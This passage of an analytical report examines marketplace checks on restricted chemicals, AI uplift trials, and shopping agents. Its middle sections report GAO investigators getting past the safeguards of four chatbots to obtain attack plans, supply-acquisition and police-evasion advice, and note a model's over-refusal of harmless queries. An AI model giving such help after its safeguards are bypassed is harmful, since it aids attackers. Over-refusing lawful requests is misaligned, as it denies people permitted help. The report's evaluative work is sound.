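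The police chose the shops and scenarios, so the results of the 82 visits can't represent all sellers. If the visits had been a random sample, the result would mean, with 95% confidence, that sellers reported fewer than 4% of such purchases. Only eight purchases were from web shops, all in 2016. None of the eight was reported, but with so few purchases, the true reporting rate online could still have been as high as 31%. The tests also took place before the current EU rules applied, and the police stopped them after 2018 because they lacked staff.

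Official checks in other countries and on other products have produced very different failure rates. The Czech Trade Inspection Authority's *2020* (2021) covers sellers of explosives precursors. NL Times' *Most online rat poison sales violate safety rules, Dutch Inspectorate finds* (2025) covers a poison widely available in weaker forms. B.T.'s *Kontrolkøbere kunne købe alkohol eller tobak i hver tredje kontrol* (2026) offers a comparison with a more familiar buyer check, reporting how often Danish shops sold age-restricted goods to young test buyers.

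| Source | What officials checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruize and Gruter | Whether sellers reported suspicious purchases of precursors, 2016–2018 | 82 test purchases | No reports |
| Czech Trade Inspection Authority | Precursor sellers' compliance with the law, 2020 | 88 inspections | Violations in 8 (9%) |
| NL Times | Dutch web pages advertising rodent poisons | 145 pages | 65.5% broke the rules |
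| BVL | Online pesticide offers to German consumers, 2025 | 2,334 offers | Just over half unlawful |
| B.T. | Sales of alcohol, nicotine or tobacco to young buyers, July 2024 to June 2026 | 3,622 test visits | Unlawful sales in 1,206 (33%) |

The failure rate was lower in the Czech inspections than in the Dutch test purchases, but the two methods can give different results for the same shop. A seller may have the right labels, records and staff instructions and still fail to react to a suspicious order.

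Most violations on the rodent-poison pages concerned information, and 57% of the pages lacked required safety warnings. About 14 pages (9.7%) offered products for professional use to ordinary consumers, which is the finding most relevant to buyer checks. The inspectorate contacted six companies about prohibited sales. Three stopped voluntarily, and the other three received formal warnings. BVL's figure also includes both offers with missing information and unauthorised products. German officials choose which sellers to check partly based on complaints and other signs of risk, and BVL says the results are not representative.

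In the Danish test, sellers in physical shops only had to ask young customers for an identity document and compare the date of birth with an age limit, yet they made an unlawful sale in a third of visits. Judging whether a business needs a particular chemical is much harder, though specialist chemical suppliers may take more care than a busy shop.

Reporters from the Beijing News bought chemicals online without showing any qualification, but some shops' pages refused a repeat order from the same account. The platforms could therefore limit purchases automatically even when nobody had checked the buyer. The newspaper did not choose shops at random or publish a failure rate, so its findings show that such sales happen but not how common they are.

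None of these programmes measured how often a marketplace stopped an order that its seller had accepted. A regulator could estimate this rate to within five percentage points by making about 400 randomly chosen purchases. The Danish authority carried out roughly nine times that many visits in two years. The police would need to supervise the purchases and make sure the chemicals were handed over safely afterwards.

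### Privacy, small sellers and the security gained

The Dutch police team tries to limit the harm that a mistaken report can do to a lawful customer. It believes that most people in its reports have no bad intentions, so it treats them as people involved in a report rather than as suspects, and keeps their names out of the main police database. Being labelled as involved with explosives has caused innocent people trouble in the past.

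Kruize and Gruter give the example of cleaners with a migration background who lived in Germany and regularly bought large amounts of a cleaning product in the Netherlands, where it was cheaper. The purchases were unusual but lawful. A judgement that a customer seems out of place can easily reflect prejudice, and the European Commission cautions against applying its warning signs in a discriminatory way. Questions about the product and its purpose are fairer because every customer can answer them.

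The European Commission also says that a seller documenting identity must record at least the name and document number, but need not store a copy of the document. This matters for small sellers, who may receive scans of identity documents by email and have no secure system for them. A marketplace could reduce the risk by checking documents itself and giving the seller only the result, but it would then hold a larger collection of sensitive data.

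Strict checks can also discourage lawful buyers from using the official route. Only 20 people applied for a Dutch precursor licence from 2017 to 2020. They submitted 21 applications, and the authorities approved 11. Another 54 people took the first step but never applied. The licence was free, but applicants had to pay more than €30 for a certificate of good conduct and collect the licence in Utrecht. Kruize and Gruter suspected that more hobbyists obtained restricted substances without a licence than applied for one. They concluded that the government should have banned private purchases or made the scheme easier to use.

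The security benefit is hard to estimate because the Dutch police did not record the outcomes of their investigations. However, police staff told the evaluators that reports about poisons outside the precursor lists might have prevented suicides. Even a few prevented suicides would justify considerable inconvenience, since there were only about 100 registered reports a year in the whole country.

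Identity and purpose checks seem reasonable for the most tightly controlled chemicals, since few private individuals need them and regular business customers need a full check only once a year. Extensive monitoring of more ordinary products is less clearly justified, because it affects far more people and nobody has measured what it prevents. The European Commission asked about costs and effects on fundamental rights in its 2025 consultation on the explosives rules. Whether these requirements are reasonable for small sellers depends partly on how much help they get. The Dutch inspectorate had only three inspectors for explosives and precursors, so most sellers could expect little individual advice. A marketplace can build one tool for checking licences and customer statements and offer it to all its sellers, which would cost much less than having each seller develop its own.

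## What tests show when chatbots are asked about obtaining restricted goods

Someone who can't satisfy a seller's questions about identity and purpose might ask a chatbot for help. The same person could also use a search engine or read a specialist forum, so even an alarming answer may add little to what they could already find. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other public tools. In one study of illegal wildlife products, chatbots did more than Google to discourage a purchase. In the largest trial of attack planning, a model gave a clear advantage with only one of four kinds of weapon. No published test seems to have measured uplift separately for buying restricted materials.

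### What a model adds to a search engine

Suppose 100 people spend a day planning how to obtain a restricted material with only a search engine, and experts judge that 30 of the plans would work. Another 100 people use a chatbot, and 36 of their plans would work. The uplift from the chatbot is six plans, so a headline saying only that it helped produce 36 workable plans would be true but misleading. Even the difference of six could be due to chance, since with groups of this size it would have to be about 13 to pass the usual statistical test.

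Test results also depend on how much time participants have. Someone with a month may be able to use a search engine to find everything that a chatbot puts together in an afternoon. A model that only saves time will therefore look more useful in a one-day test than it would over a long plot, although saving time matters if the person would otherwise have given up. The search-engine baseline is also changing, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results.

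Tests also differ in the kind of help they count. A model may be able to pick the right definition of "umbrella", the traders' code word for a banned product, from a list. It may also be able to explain the term, which is mostly useful to moderators, parents and researchers. Giving usable purchasing advice is much harder, because the advice has to fit the buyer's country and legal status and the goods on sale that week, and it works only if a seller accepts the order.

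Much purchasing advice is lawful, such as telling a buyer which licence to apply for, so a test that counts every answer about buying a chemical as dangerous would exaggerate the problem.

Security Magazine describes a test of ten chatbots in which researchers posed as users interested in violence and asked about weapons and places to attack. They recorded whether each chatbot gave actionable information, tried to give it and failed, or refused. Counting only refusals would have treated the failed attempts as successes for the user. Some chatbots discouraged violence but supplied the information anyway, so a warning doesn't make the rest of an answer harmless. The categories describe only the chatbots' answers and don't measure what a search would have found.

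### Multiple-choice tests and refusal rates

WMDP-Chem is a set of 408 four-option multiple-choice questions about chemical weapons, including some about procurement. It is part of a larger test that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The researchers left out the most sensitive information, so the questions cover knowledge related to dangerous work but don't explain how to do it.

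A model that guesses at random will get about a quarter of the questions right, which inflates every score. If a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

60% + (40% × 25%) = 70%.

The multiple-choice format also makes the questions easier because the right answer is always on the page, so the model only has to recognise it. A real buyer has no list of four options and may not know what to ask. Fixed questions suit procurement especially poorly because laws, stocks and sellers' habits change while the answer key stays the same.

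Obtaining something also takes several steps. If a purchase required six correct decisions and a model was right about each 85% of the time, all six would be right in about 38% of attempts (0.85⁶). The true figure could be higher, because errors may cluster and an alert buyer may notice some of them. The score doesn't measure this, because the test has no buyer using the answers and no seller questioning the order. It also has no comparison with a person using a search engine.

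Low scores on the test are more informative than high ones, because a model that can't recognise the right answer is unlikely to give good advice from memory. Li and colleagues designed the test partly to check whether developers had removed hazardous knowledge from a model. A chatbot with web access might still look the answer up.

Two biology studies show how far correct answers can be from practical success. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. In *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks*, 57 novices working on a computer were about four times as accurate with help from AI models. In *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology*, 153 novices did practical laboratory work, and those with AI showed no significant advantage on the main outcome and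 a modest one on intermediate steps. The tasks differed, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that knowing the answer is often easier than doing the work.

Developers also publish refusal rates, but even if they are accurate, these don't measure uplift, since a refused user can go back to a search engine. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) states that Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. If Beam received 10,000 questions about chemicals, 20 of them harmful, at those rates it would turn away about 18 of the harmful questions and about 1,850 of the harmless ones. The real number of mistakes would probably be lower, because test questions tend to be more borderline than ordinary ones. The published rates are also averages over many kinds of harm, so the rates for chemical questions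 may differ.

### Chatbots and Google on illegal wildlife

In *Assessing safeguards against the illegal wildlife trade on AI platforms* (*Conservation Biology*, 2026), David Roberts and Jason Nurse of the University of Kent compared chatbots with a search engine and tested how well the chatbots' safeguards handled requests connected with the trade in threatened species. According to the university's announcement, *AI platforms offer promise in limiting the illegal wildlife trade* (Miller, 2026), the chatbots did better overall than a standard Google search at preventing potentially illegal trade. Google's Gemini performed best, closely followed by DeepSeek, Grok and ChatGPT.

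Miller ranks the platforms but doesn't give their scores, so the lead over Google could be large or small. The lead probably exists because a search engine mainly returns pages that match the request, many of them from sellers, while a chatbot writes its own answer and can mention the law. Roberts and Nurse found that some platforms did add information, particularly on legality, that could help a would-be customer make a better decision.

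A warning that a purchase may be illegal is most useful to people who don't realise it. Somebody who already knows and doesn't care will skip the warning and look for a seller. The researchers also found answers that linked to websites that might be trading illegally. Such a link is closer to usable purchasing advice than any explanation of a term, because it takes the user straight to an offer. But a search engine would probably have returned similar links, so their presence alone doesn't show that the chatbots made restricted goods easier to obtain.

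Protection also varied by species. It was strongest for slow lorises, chimpanzees and tigers, and weakest for corals, tarantulas and orchids, which Roberts considers of equal concern. Roberts suggests the difference may reflect which species interest society, since the models learn from online text and people write more about tigers.

The law may also explain some of the difference. Hobbyists can lawfully buy many corals, tarantulas and orchids, depending on the species and where the specimen came from, while hardly anyone can lawfully buy a tiger. Flatly refusing a request to buy a tiger is therefore nearly always right, but the same response would often be wrong for an orchid or a chemical with lawful buyers.

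Chatbots may answer more carefully about notorious chemicals than about obscure ones, as they do with animals. This needs testing, because developers have put far more work into preventing help with chemical weapons than with orchid trafficking. The possibility is still a good reason for testers to include little-known materials in their samples, since a chatbot that handles ten famous poisons well could handle the rest badly.

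### Amazon's trial of attack planning

Amazon runs a marketplace and also develops AI models. Gupta and colleagues, who work or worked at Amazon or the firm Nemesys Insights, tested whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They invited more than 7,000 people. Over 2,000 registered, and 527 took part and produced usable plans. For most of the domains, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The trial therefore doesn't cover trained chemists or experienced traders, who might gain more or less from a model.

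The researchers gave each participant a fictional attacker to impersonate, along with a weapon material, a target and a budget. Participants then planned the remaining stages, including resource acquisition. That stage covered raw materials, equipment and any people the attacker would need, so it was broader than buying from a marketplace.

A control group planned for a day using the internet and a traditional search engine, while a treatment group planned for a day with the model. A crossover group used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The researchers measured two kinds of uplift by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the first-day plans written without the model, and the crossover group's revised plans with its original ones.

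Some of the improvement in the revised plans on the second day could have come from the additional time rather than the model. The crossover group had four extra hours and a fresh look at their work, but nobody in the control group returned to revise a plan without the model.

Experts graded the plans without knowing whether a model was involved. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan, and another joined them when they disagreed widely. The technical experts rated each stage's accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The operational experts, whose fields included terrorism and law enforcement, estimated how likely the attacker was to complete each stage and how likely the security forces were to stop the plot during it. For the acquisition stage, that last estimate is the closest measure of whether somebody would notice the purchases, though it wouldn't capture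 a seller who simply declined an order.

Gupta and colleagues set a demanding test for "material" uplift. At least one score, for at least one stage or for the plan as a whole, had to satisfy both of these conditions:

- The difference had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, a trial that makes dozens of comparisons would probably find a few "significant" differences by chance.
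- The improvement had to be at least 10% of the range of the score, which is ten percentage points on an estimate of the chance of success.

Both had to hold for the plans written from scratch and for the revised plans.

| Domain | Participants | Expert-level instruction from the model | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 139 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 120 | 68% | Yes |
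| Nuclear | 135 | 26% | No |

(The groups add up to 531, slightly more than the 527 that Gupta and colleagues report in total.)

Only the radiological domain met the test, and they describe the result as slightly above the threshold. They focus on the better technical scores of plans written with the model from the start. In the chemical domain, they found no technical uplift, but the operational side of the plans improved when participants revised them with the model, and came close to the threshold. This result is one of the harder ones to interpret because nobody revised a plan without the model.

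Gupta and colleagues plot the scores for each stage but discuss their findings by domain, so they state no conclusion about acquisition. Under their rule for material uplift, a domain passed if any one of its stages did. The chemical, biological and nuclear domains all failed, so the acquisition stage can't have passed in any of them. In the radiological domain, the improvement may have been in acquisition or in another stage.

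"No material uplift" is also a weaker finding than "no uplift". In the chemical domain, 45 people used the model from the start and 92 planned without it. If the experts' estimates of success typically varied by 20 percentage points from plan to plan, and the researchers made 20 comparisons in each domain, the gap between these groups would have to reach about 11 points to count as significant. A model that truly improved the chance of success by ten points would then pass that part of the test only about 40% of the time. A strict rule is sensible for avoiding false alarms, but it could easily miss a moderate benefit.

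The chemical results also show that a model can explain well without making its users much more capable. Experts rated the model's teaching as equal to a specialist's in 69% of cases, the highest share in any domain. Yet participants who used the model didn't write materially better chemical plans than those with a search engine, and technical experts gave model-assisted plans an average 11% chance of successfully delivering the weapon. Gupta and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks can't predict how much a model will help in a particular domain. Their figures support this, since a developer that had measured only the quality of instruction would have ranked the chemical and radiological risks about equally.

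Nobody carried out any part of these plans, so the graders had to estimate whether an attacker could obtain the materials, with no refused orders or suspicious sellers to check their estimates against. They also had instructions not to mark plans down for being brief, because a real attacker would have weeks or months to fill in the details. This is fair to the participants, but it makes the scores less useful for assessing purchasing, where small details can determine whether an order goes through.

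Before wider release, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the areas where it had given uplift and updated its content moderation system. When the tests were repeated, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The trial's results therefore describe a version the public never had. Amazon was also judging its own product, although blind grading and a rule fixed before the data came in left it less room to choose a favorable result.

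Earlier trials mostly found little uplift, but none of the ten listed by Gupta and colleagues was designed to measure whether a model helps someone buy a restricted material, and nearly all were about biology. In the RAND Corporation's study of 15 teams, access to a language model made no significant difference to the quality of plans. A trial by OpenAI with 100 people found at most a mild benefit. Anthropic's 2025 trials found larger gains, of 2.53 times for one model and 1.7 times for another, but with only eight to ten people in each group. Most of these studies tested models that newer ones surpassed long ago.

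### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for the US Congress, posed as would-be attackers and questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four produced feasible information for an attack in less than 12 hours each. Two tests concerned explosives and two concerned the electrical grid. The platforms' safeguards responded in every test, but the investigators got past them each time.

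Some answers included advice on obtaining equipment or supplies. In the two grid tests, the chatbots identified particular equipment and how to acquire it, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). In both explosives tests, they suggested ways to avoid police attention, and one plan included advice about buying supplies. This is the clearest public evidence that popular chatbots can be made to give purchasing advice to someone with an obviously harmful aim.

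GAO's test is much weaker evidence that the chatbots' advice would have worked than that they gave it. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. A bomb expert can judge whether a device would function but is less able to predict whether a chemical supplier would question the buyer. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that GAO did not test every step. GAO called a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry out the actions. Some details were wrong, including a map with misplaced roads.

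GAO ran only four tests, trying one scenario once on each platform, and Kevin Walsh, the official in charge, said this was not a statistically significant sample. If the four had been random attempts on a single chatbot, four successes would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%. That rate would be worrying for a request of this kind, so the small sample is more a reason to avoid comparing platforms than a reason to be reassured by the overall result. GAO also didn't reveal which chatbot gave which answers, which prevents such comparisons.

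GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but is concerned that the chatbots turned it into a plan within hours, when a person might have needed weeks or months. Whether that counts as uplift depends on how much the time matters, and GAO had no comparison group attempting the same task with a search engine. Amazon's trial included a search-only group, whose members wrote complete plans in a six-hour session. In three of the four domains, participants who used the model did not do materially better. The tasks were very different, and Amazon's participants didn't have to choose a weapon or a target. Still, the comparison suggests that GAO's "weeks or months" probably overestimates the time a chatbot saves, at least for a written plan.

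GAO's result also seems to conflict with the Kent study, in which three of the same platforms discouraged illegal trade better than Google did. The most likely explanation is that the two projects involved different kinds of user. Roberts and Nurse's findings are most encouraging for consumers who might be put off by learning that a purchase is illegal. GAO's investigators impersonated people who had already decided to break the law, and they set out to defeat the safeguards. A chatbot can be safer than a search engine for the first kind of user and still give the second kind the help they want.

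GAO sent one company's model more than 300 prompts. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), company representatives said that about a third led to harmless answers, a third were refused, and others were redirected towards something less harmful. The investigators still obtained the information they wanted, although the safeguards look quite effective when prompts are counted individually. The more relevant measure is therefore how often a determined user gets something usable.

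The four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI and Google added that GAO had used older models, so the results may not describe today's chatbots. But newer models are more capable, and an answer that gets past their safeguards may be more useful than the ones GAO received. Only repeating the tests, preferably with a comparison group that uses only web search, could show whether the risk has risen or fallen.

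### Documented criminal cases

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots with chatbot support. It cites the arrest of a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that the teenager had used AI in the planning, but most details of the case remain secret.

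Organized groups use AI as well as isolated individuals. ICCT also describes interviews by a Cambridge University project with members of the militant group Boko Haram, who said they used chatbots "a lot" to improve their operations. Other jihadist groups have given their regional affiliates training and guidelines on generative AI. Members of armed groups may exaggerate their technical skill, but they have less reason to invent training materials.

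These cases are strong evidence that people planning attacks use chatbots, but much weaker evidence that chatbots make them more capable. Chatbots are now so common that some plotters would consult them even if the answers didn't help, just as earlier plotters used search engines and maps. A count of plots doesn't distinguish people who learned something essential from a chatbot from those who used one to confirm what a website had already explained. The cases also come disproportionately from people the authorities caught. Plotters whose questions about weapons were stored on a commercial chatbot's servers may have been easier to catch than others, so successful use of AI could be rarer or more common than the known cases imply.

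ABC News reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried unsuccessfully to build missiles with the help of its model. An attempt like this could fail because the model refused, because its advice was wrong, or because the users couldn't get the parts. The last possibility would be the most interesting for marketplaces, since it would mean that controls on goods had stopped an attempt that controls on information had failed to prevent.

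The number of plots is weak evidence about acquisition, because a plot can involve AI at many stages and a would-be attacker may use ordinary objects that no marketplace restricts. To establish that a chatbot helped someone obtain a restricted material, investigators would need to match the conversation with the purchase and find out whether the advice was new to the buyer, whether the buyer followed it, and whether the seller would otherwise have refused. Police may already hold both the chat logs and the order records in some of these cases. Even a general published account of how the conversations related to the purchases would be better evidence about purchasing than any of the tests, because no tester placed an order with a real seller to find out whether the advice worked.

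## How AI advice and shopping agents change the value of each check

AI advice probably weakens some marketplace checks much more than others, because a chatbot can explain a term or help someone write a convincing message but can't issue a licence or sign for a parcel. Shopping agents, which search, list or buy on a user's behalf, raise a different problem because the platform learns less about the user.

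### What each check depends on

Marketplace checks rely on four kinds of obstacle, and many checks rely on more than one.

| Obstacle | Examples | Likely effect of cheap expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Secret vocabulary | Slang lexicons; unpublished search terms | Weakens the check, if the vocabulary was still secret |
| Effort | Forms; questions about purpose; time spent finding a supplier | Weakens the check most |
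| Identity | Licences; company registers; bank accounts; sanctions lists | Small, if the seller consults the official record |
| Physical delivery | Warehouse and customs inspections; the courier's check at the door | Almost none |

Vocabulary is an unusual case because AI helps detectors as well as evaders.

Effort probably deters some people who are willing to ignore the rules. Someone acting on impulse or in a crisis may give up if a purchase takes days of reading and correspondence, and a chatbot shortens that work. Questions about intended use also depend partly on effort, because the customer has to know enough about a trade to describe it sensibly. Language models can write a sensible description of nearly any trade. A seller learns more by comparing the answer with records the customer didn't write, such as a company register or the account's earlier orders.

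Identity checks depend on information held by someone other than the buyer. Understanding a licensing scheme doesn't give a person a licence, and the issuing authority can confirm whether they have one. A seller who only looks at a scan gets less protection, because AI has also made convincing fake images easy to make. Identity checks also can't stop a licensed buyer who has bad intentions.

AI advice has the least effect on checks made at delivery. If a courier compares the recipient's face with an identity document, the recipient has to be there. But this check is expensive, and it works only if the courier knows that the parcel requires it.

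### Why shared weaknesses matter more than one weak filter

If a sale has to pass several checks, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the shares of unlawful attempts that each one catches, the chance of passing all of them is

(1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ).

Suppose three checks catch 60%, 50% and 40% of the attempts that reach them. These rates are invented, because nobody has published real ones for restricted materials. The share of attempts that passes all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. If the first check becomes half as effective, the share rises to 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21%. That is a serious loss, but the other two checks still stop most of what the first one misses.

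If all three checks relied on the buyer's ignorance of the trade, and AI advice halved the share that each one stops, the share that passes all three would rise to 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 42%, which is three and a half times the original figure. Because the effects multiply, moderate losses in each check could badly weaken the whole system. Adding another check of the same kind would help less than expected, because the same advice would weaken that one too.

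The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, so that getting past one doesn't make an attempt any more likely to get past the next. This is often false even without AI. Imagine that half of the attempts come from people who know the trade, and the three checks' catch rates for them are only 30%, 25% and 20%. The other half come from novices, for whom the catch rates are 90%, 75% and 60%. The average catch rates are still 60%, 50% and 40%, but 42% of the experts' attempts pass and only 1% of the novices' do. Overall, 21.5% of attempts pass, while a marketplace that multiplied its average pass rates would expect 12%.

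In this example, AI advice that made every novice as capable as the experts would raise the overall rate from 21.5% to 42%. Real advice probably has a much smaller effect, since most trials have found little uplift. But the example shows why a marketplace should measure its checks together, by following test purchases from listing to delivery, rather than separately.

It also shows the value of a check that doesn't depend on what the buyer knows. A fourth check of this kind that caught half of all attempts would cut the 42% to 21%. To get back to 12%, it would have to catch about 71%. A licence lookup or a check at the door might be that effective for the few products that justify the cost.

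### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Much of the vocabulary was public long before chatbots. The DEA publishes its slang list, and anyone could look up a term in a search engine. Sceptics can argue that chatbots therefore had little secrecy left to remove. If so, the first check in the worked example would have fallen to 30% years ago, and 21% of attempts would already pass. Halving the other two rates would then double the share that passes instead of multiplying it by three and a half. This is a good argument about vocabulary, but it hardly applies to effort, which search engines reduced much less.

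Another objection is that AI gives poor advice about where to buy things. Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands in September 2026 and collected 6,795 answers. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that about 9% of the answers contained a risky site, such as a shop impersonating a brand, a suspected seller of counterfeits or an abandoned domain that a fraudster could take over. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

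Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of its risky answers. Questions about international delivery and regional shops produced risky sites 16% of the time, and the chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for the brand. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as a brand's official shop and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

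These errors could harm many shoppers, but they would do little to stop someone seeking a restricted material. About 5% of all the answers (57% of 9%) recommended a risky shop. Adding a check with a 5% failure rate to the worked example would lower the share of attempts that pass from 42% to about 40%. The failure rate for restricted materials could be far higher. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones, which suggests that chatbots do worse when less has been written about a product. However, Podqi didn't test restricted goods, and it sells protection against the problem it measured.

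Marketplaces also can't count on these errors continuing. The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but chatbot companies have a strong incentive to fix these mistakes for ordinary shoppers, and the fixes might also help people trying to buy restricted materials.

Other tests give very different error rates, depending on the question. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that when a security firm asked about the login pages of large banks and retailers, only 1.7% of AI answers contained a malicious link. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the marketing agency Fractl got AI models to recommend a nonexistent company in up to 100% of test runs. About half of the suggested brands also changed when researchers asked the same question twice. A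 buyer who relied on such advice would have to verify every supplier, so the chatbot would save them less effort.

People already use AI to look for illicit goods despite these errors. A survey covered by Digital Journal found that 28% of people who buy counterfeits use AI tools to look for them. The survey doesn't establish how often the tools help. Many buyers of fake handbags also risk little if a shop turns out to be fraudulent, whereas someone cheated while trying to buy a restricted material could hardly complain to the police.

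Sellers' use of AI may also put buyers off. Open Measures, a firm that makes tools for monitoring harmful online content, examined a forum where sellers advertise and then direct buyers elsewhere to pay in *Increased AI Usage in Dark Web Markets* (December 2026). Sellers of illegal and semi-legal goods have used AI to automate their operations, which has given some prospective buyers second thoughts. A plausible explanation is that a detailed, well-written offer used to be modest evidence of a real seller, but AI has made such offers almost effortless to produce. If so, this loss of evidence would damage trust among criminals as well as the checks on a lawful marketplace.

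But the same report found that advertisements for prescription medicines increased steadily over the year. More advertisements don't necessarily mean more sales, particularly if software writes them, and Open Measures gives no figures for completed purchases. Its evidence supports the claim that some buyers hesitate, but not the claim that the trade is shrinking. Buyers who distrust new sellers may also return to ones they already know, which would not reduce the harm.

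The last objection is that each attempt can expose the buyer. Suppose each blocked attempt has a one-in-five chance of leading to a report that ends the plot, and the buyer otherwise tries again. A buyer with a 12% chance of passing the checks each time would eventually succeed in about 41% of cases, and one with a 42% chance would succeed in about 78%. If nobody reported anything, a persistent buyer would eventually succeed at either rate. The value of every other check therefore depends heavily on reporting, and the Dutch test purchases showed how unreliable reporting can be.

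Together, these objections make it unlikely that AI advice has halved every catch rate. The concern about effort remains, because a model that is wrong about where to buy something can still be good at explaining procedures and drafting messages. Marketplaces would be unwise to depend on chatbots staying unreliable when they could give more weight to licence and delivery checks.

### Dots, Muse and Instinct

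Meta's shopping agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users within about six weeks of its launch in the United States and Canada, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese news report on the American holiday sales. About a quarter of those users shop through it, and their orders average about $200. OpenAI announced its own agents, called Dots, in September 2026 to compete with Muse, according to Bisaha's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). Instinct, an invite-only assistant, became popular that summer among investors and people who work at start-ups.

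Agents still place only 0.4% of online orders worldwide, accounting for 0.2% of their value, according to 凤凰网. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agents' orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total over the same days a year earlier, about 2,000 times as much.

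But growth has been very fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which tracks orders at merchants that use its services, reports 197 times as many agent orders in the holiday week as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. 凤凰网's figures imply instead that agent orders are smaller than average, so the available data probably cover quite different groups of shops.

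Many people will let an agent search but not pay. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. The agents' performance gives shoppers some reason for caution. 凤凰网 describes a Visa test in which 22 models attempted 15 shopping tasks. The models failed in 42.8% of runs, and in 54% of those failed runs (about 23% of all runs) they still decided to buy something. The test didn't include real payments.

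For restricted materials, such mistakes could create false alarms. An agent looking for a cleaning product might choose an industrial version that its user isn't allowed to buy. The order would look suspicious even though the user had never seen the product's name. After many such orders, a seller might start treating suspicious orders as software errors and miss a deliberate attempt to buy a restricted material.

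### eBay's ban and a locked account

eBay began restricting agents before most of these products existed. Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) found a new policy in the site's robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors. It prohibited "buy-for-me agents" and any automated process that tried to place an order "without human review". TechSpot reports that the file reserves checkout for human users, but points out that robots.txt can't fully keep software out. A program has to choose to follow it.

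eBay then put the ban in its user agreement, which is a contract. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, reports that the new terms took effect on 20 February 2026. According to TechSpot, an AI service can still operate on the site if it gets eBay's permission first. eBay's stated aim was to preserve the experience of human buyers, as Mingas (2026), in *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, explains, and the company was also concerned about revenue. Any benefit for the control of restricted materials is a side effect.

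The ban hasn't kept agents off eBay. Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like 'complete anarchy'* (2026) reports that more than 20 new listings appeared in quick succession on the eBay account of Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer who was trying out Instinct in early October. eBay removed the listings, reset the password and locked the account, then sent an email suggesting that someone had accessed it without permission.

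eBay's system was right that the activity was unusual but wrong about the reason. Its response was also sensible, because a burst of listings is a good sign of a stolen account as long as ordinary sellers rarely produce one. Agents change that. Suppose a site has a million accounts, of which thieves have taken over 100, and half of the stolen accounts post listings in bursts. If only 100 lawful sellers do the same, a burst detector has a precision of 50 ÷ 150, or 33%. If 2% of sellers then start using agents, and one in ten of those agents posts in bursts, the detector flags another 2,000 or so lawful accounts. Its precision drops to about 2%, although the thieves have done nothing differently.

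### What platforms stop seeing

Signals other than speed also lose meaning. Platforms can learn from what a customer searches for first, how long they spend reading a page and whether they hesitate at a warning. They can also compare the device and location with those of earlier visits. When an agent runs on a technology company's computers, these signals may describe the agent much more than the user, so two customers with very different intentions could produce almost identical visits.

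Questioning a buyer also becomes a less useful check. A shopping agent may answer a seller's questions fluently without the buyer ever reading the reply, so a good answer is weaker evidence than it used to be. A bad answer is also harder to interpret, because the agent may have misunderstood the question.

The platform still has the order, payment details, account history and delivery address, which matter more for restricted materials than mouse movements do. A licence check works the same way whether a person or a program fills in the form. Marketplaces that relied on behaviour because they weren't checking identity therefore lose the most.

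Some information moves to the company that runs the agent, which has the user's instructions and perhaps the reason for the purchase. That company may also see the user's orders across several marketplaces, which no single marketplace can see.

### Identifying the agent and the person

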